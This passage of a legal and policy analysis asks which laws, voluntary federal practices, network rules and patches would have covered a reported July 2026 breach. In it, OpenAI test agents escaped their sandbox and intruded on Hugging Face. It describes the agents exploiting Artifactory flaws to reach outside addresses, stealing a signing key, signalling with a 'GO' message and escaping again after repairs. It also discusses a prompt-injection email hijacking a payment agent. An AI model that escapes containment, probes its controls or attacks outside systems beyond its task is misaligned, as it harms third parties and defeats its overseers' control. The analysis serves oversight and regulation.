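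Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how the breach differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988, and it disabled thousands of computers. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that he intended to access the computers, but not that he intended to damage them. Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI aimed its agents at test programs and so did not intend the access.

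Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) raise the same question about Anthropic in *AI Gone Rogue*. Its testers wanted Claude to break into a company, but a fictional one, so intent is disputable there too. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a developer whose managers knew that agents were inside a third party's systems and let them continue. OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only after it had ended.

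A Mondaq article suggests that negligence fits better, because OpenAI deliberately switched off safety filters and ran models capable of attacks in an environment that failed to contain them. A negligence claim does not require proof of intent, but Hugging Face would have to bring it and prove its losses.

The clearest existing duties fell on the victim. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that data breach notification rules apply to a hacked company as before, while the position of the agent's operator is much less certain.

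### The October practices

The federal practices of October 2026 cover almost all of the July breach, which is unsurprising because the agencies published them three months after it. According to the National Law Review, the practices apply to training and evaluation, and an event can count as a control incident even if no one is injured.

The definition excludes actions directed by "any adversarial source". In July, one agent attacked after another posted "GO", so the attack would fall outside the definition if the agent that posted "GO" counted as an adversarial source. The better reading is that it does not, because both agents belonged to the same operator and neither was hostile to the other. The definition also refers to "one or more" agents, so it can treat their conduct as a single incident.

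The practices also cover near misses, so they would have called for a response to the message board and the June alert before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed. The advice to replay an incident before restarting might have falsely reassured OpenAI, since it had closed the route used in June and the agents found a different one on 8 July. Sending all traffic through a monitored gateway would have been more useful. But the practices are voluntary, and a firm following them could still judge a run safe to continue.

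### A software rule and a patch

A rule enforced by software covers unreleased models and internal tests because it applies to whatever runs behind it. In July, OpenAI had such a rule, which kept many sandboxes off the internet but let them reach Artifactory. The agents used flaws in Artifactory to make it forward their requests to outside addresses.

A better-worded rule could have closed part of this gap by limiting the final destination of every request, including those that Artifactory made. A gateway beyond Artifactory could have enforced it. But an AI laboratory might well approve Hugging Face as a destination, because researchers download models and datasets from it. A rule about destinations alone would then have allowed the agents to reach it.

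However the limits were worded, the software that enforced them would still have had flaws. It consisted of large programs that the agents could probe for days, and they broke through it repeatedly between 26 June and 19 July. At one point they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign credentials. A small gateway that agents cannot log in to or reconfigure should be harder to defeat, although it would still depend on the operating system and network equipment underneath.

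OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July also covered the right system, and they came before any harm to Hugging Face. But a patch against unauthorised access fixes only the flaws its developers know about, and these agents found new ones within a day or so of the restart.

### The results together

OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. The table compares those dates with each instrument's deadline, as if all the instruments had been in force.

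| Instrument | Does it cover the July breach? | Does it act before or after harm? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Almost certainly not, because of the testing exclusion | Mostly after | 15 days: 4 August |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | Verification before, most reports after | 72 hours: 23 July, or 30 June if the June alert counts |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, if the Commerce Department had designated the model | Either, since attempts and near misses count | 7 days: 27 July, or 4 July if the June alert counts |
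| SB 53 | The state's answer is no, but the deception category is arguable | Safety framework before, reports after | 15 days, if reportable: 4 August |
| EU AI Act | Unclear, and probably limited to GPT-5.6 Sol | Both | "Without undue delay" |
| Computer-crime law | Probably not, for lack of intent | After | None |
| October practices | Yes, but voluntary | Both | As early as feasible |
| Software-enforced network rule | Yes, but the agents got around it | Before | Immediate |
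| Routine patch | Only the flaws already known | Before, if someone finds the flaw first | None; agents escaped again within two days of the repair |

OpenAI met every deadline that starts on 20 July, at least in that it had already told the public. A reporting law would have made a difference only if the deadline had started in May or June. Lawmakers therefore have reason to define clearly which signs start the deadline, such as any unauthorised connection from an environment meant to be offline. A vague test of "reasonable belief" could reward a company for leaving an alert half investigated.

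### A hijacked commercial agent

The order changes if the failure is an ordinary hijack, such as a planted email that causes the procurement agent to send $16,000 to a thief's account.

The software rule works best in this case. A list of approved accounts blocks the payment, and the planted email gives the agent no particular reason to look for flaws in the checking program. The rule's advantage would shrink if attackers could use agents as capable as those in the July breach to attack that program.

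Computer-crime law also becomes much more useful, because a person intended the theft. The difficulty is finding the thief, who may be abroad. The law is less settled when the agent's maker is the defendant. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) describes Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser agent shops for its users. Amazon argues that Perplexity broke the anti-hacking law by not disclosing when the agent was acting for a person, and Perplexity calls this an "alarming expansion" of the law. Comet's users directed it to shop, so a ruling on whether the agent had permission might not resolve the question of intent raised by the July breach.

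The October practices would not have counted the July breach as a control incident, because their definition excludes hijacks. Their advice on narrow permissions would still have helped. SB 53 would not have applied, because nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive its developer. The FRONTIER Act might have applied if "loss of control" includes losing control to an attacker. The AI Incident Reporting Act probably would not have applied, because the agent used a valid credential for a permitted kind of action.

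The AI Kill Switch Act excludes the break-in at Hugging Face but, read literally, could cover a $16,000 theft through an agent from a large enough vendor. Its definition of a loss of control covers any system that pursues, outside testing, a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and sets no minimum harm. The examples in the definition, such as critical infrastructure, suggest that Congress would mean something more serious.

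Gardhouse and Oueslati describe another gap in EU law, which requires only model developers to address misuse, while those who build agents face general cyber-security requirements. The act lists familiar attacks such as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A regulator could stretch that category to include prompt injection, but an agent that pays invoices may not count as high-risk. Patching makes successful hijacks rarer.

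### Auditing one incident under every framework

Published audits of the July breach would replace much of this interpretation with evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services, the US Commerce Department and the EU's AI Office could each use OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation to state which clause applied, when the deadline started and what the agency could have ordered on that date. Two teams should audit the breach separately under each framework. If they reached different answers from the same facts, honest companies would too, and the definition would need rewriting.

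The audits should also cover other cases, such as the Medicare breach, Anthropic's attacks on companies it had mistaken for fictional ones, and a hijacked payment. A definition broad enough to cover the July breach might require thousands of reports about trivial errors, which officials would struggle to read. Only a court can settle how the intent requirement applies to a developer, and nobody has yet tested it on facts like these.

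Judging whether software rules or patches would have stopped the July breach would take an experiment. OpenAI or an outside evaluator could rebuild the July test environment without internet access, using simulated copies of outside services, and leave Artifactory's flaws in place. They could run the same model behind a separate gateway, then plant new flaws that the gateway's designers did not know about. If the agents stayed inside, OpenAI could have prevented the breach without repairing Artifactory first. If they still got out, the remaining protection would have been someone willing to end the test on 27 June, and the dispute would again be about who should have had the power to do that.
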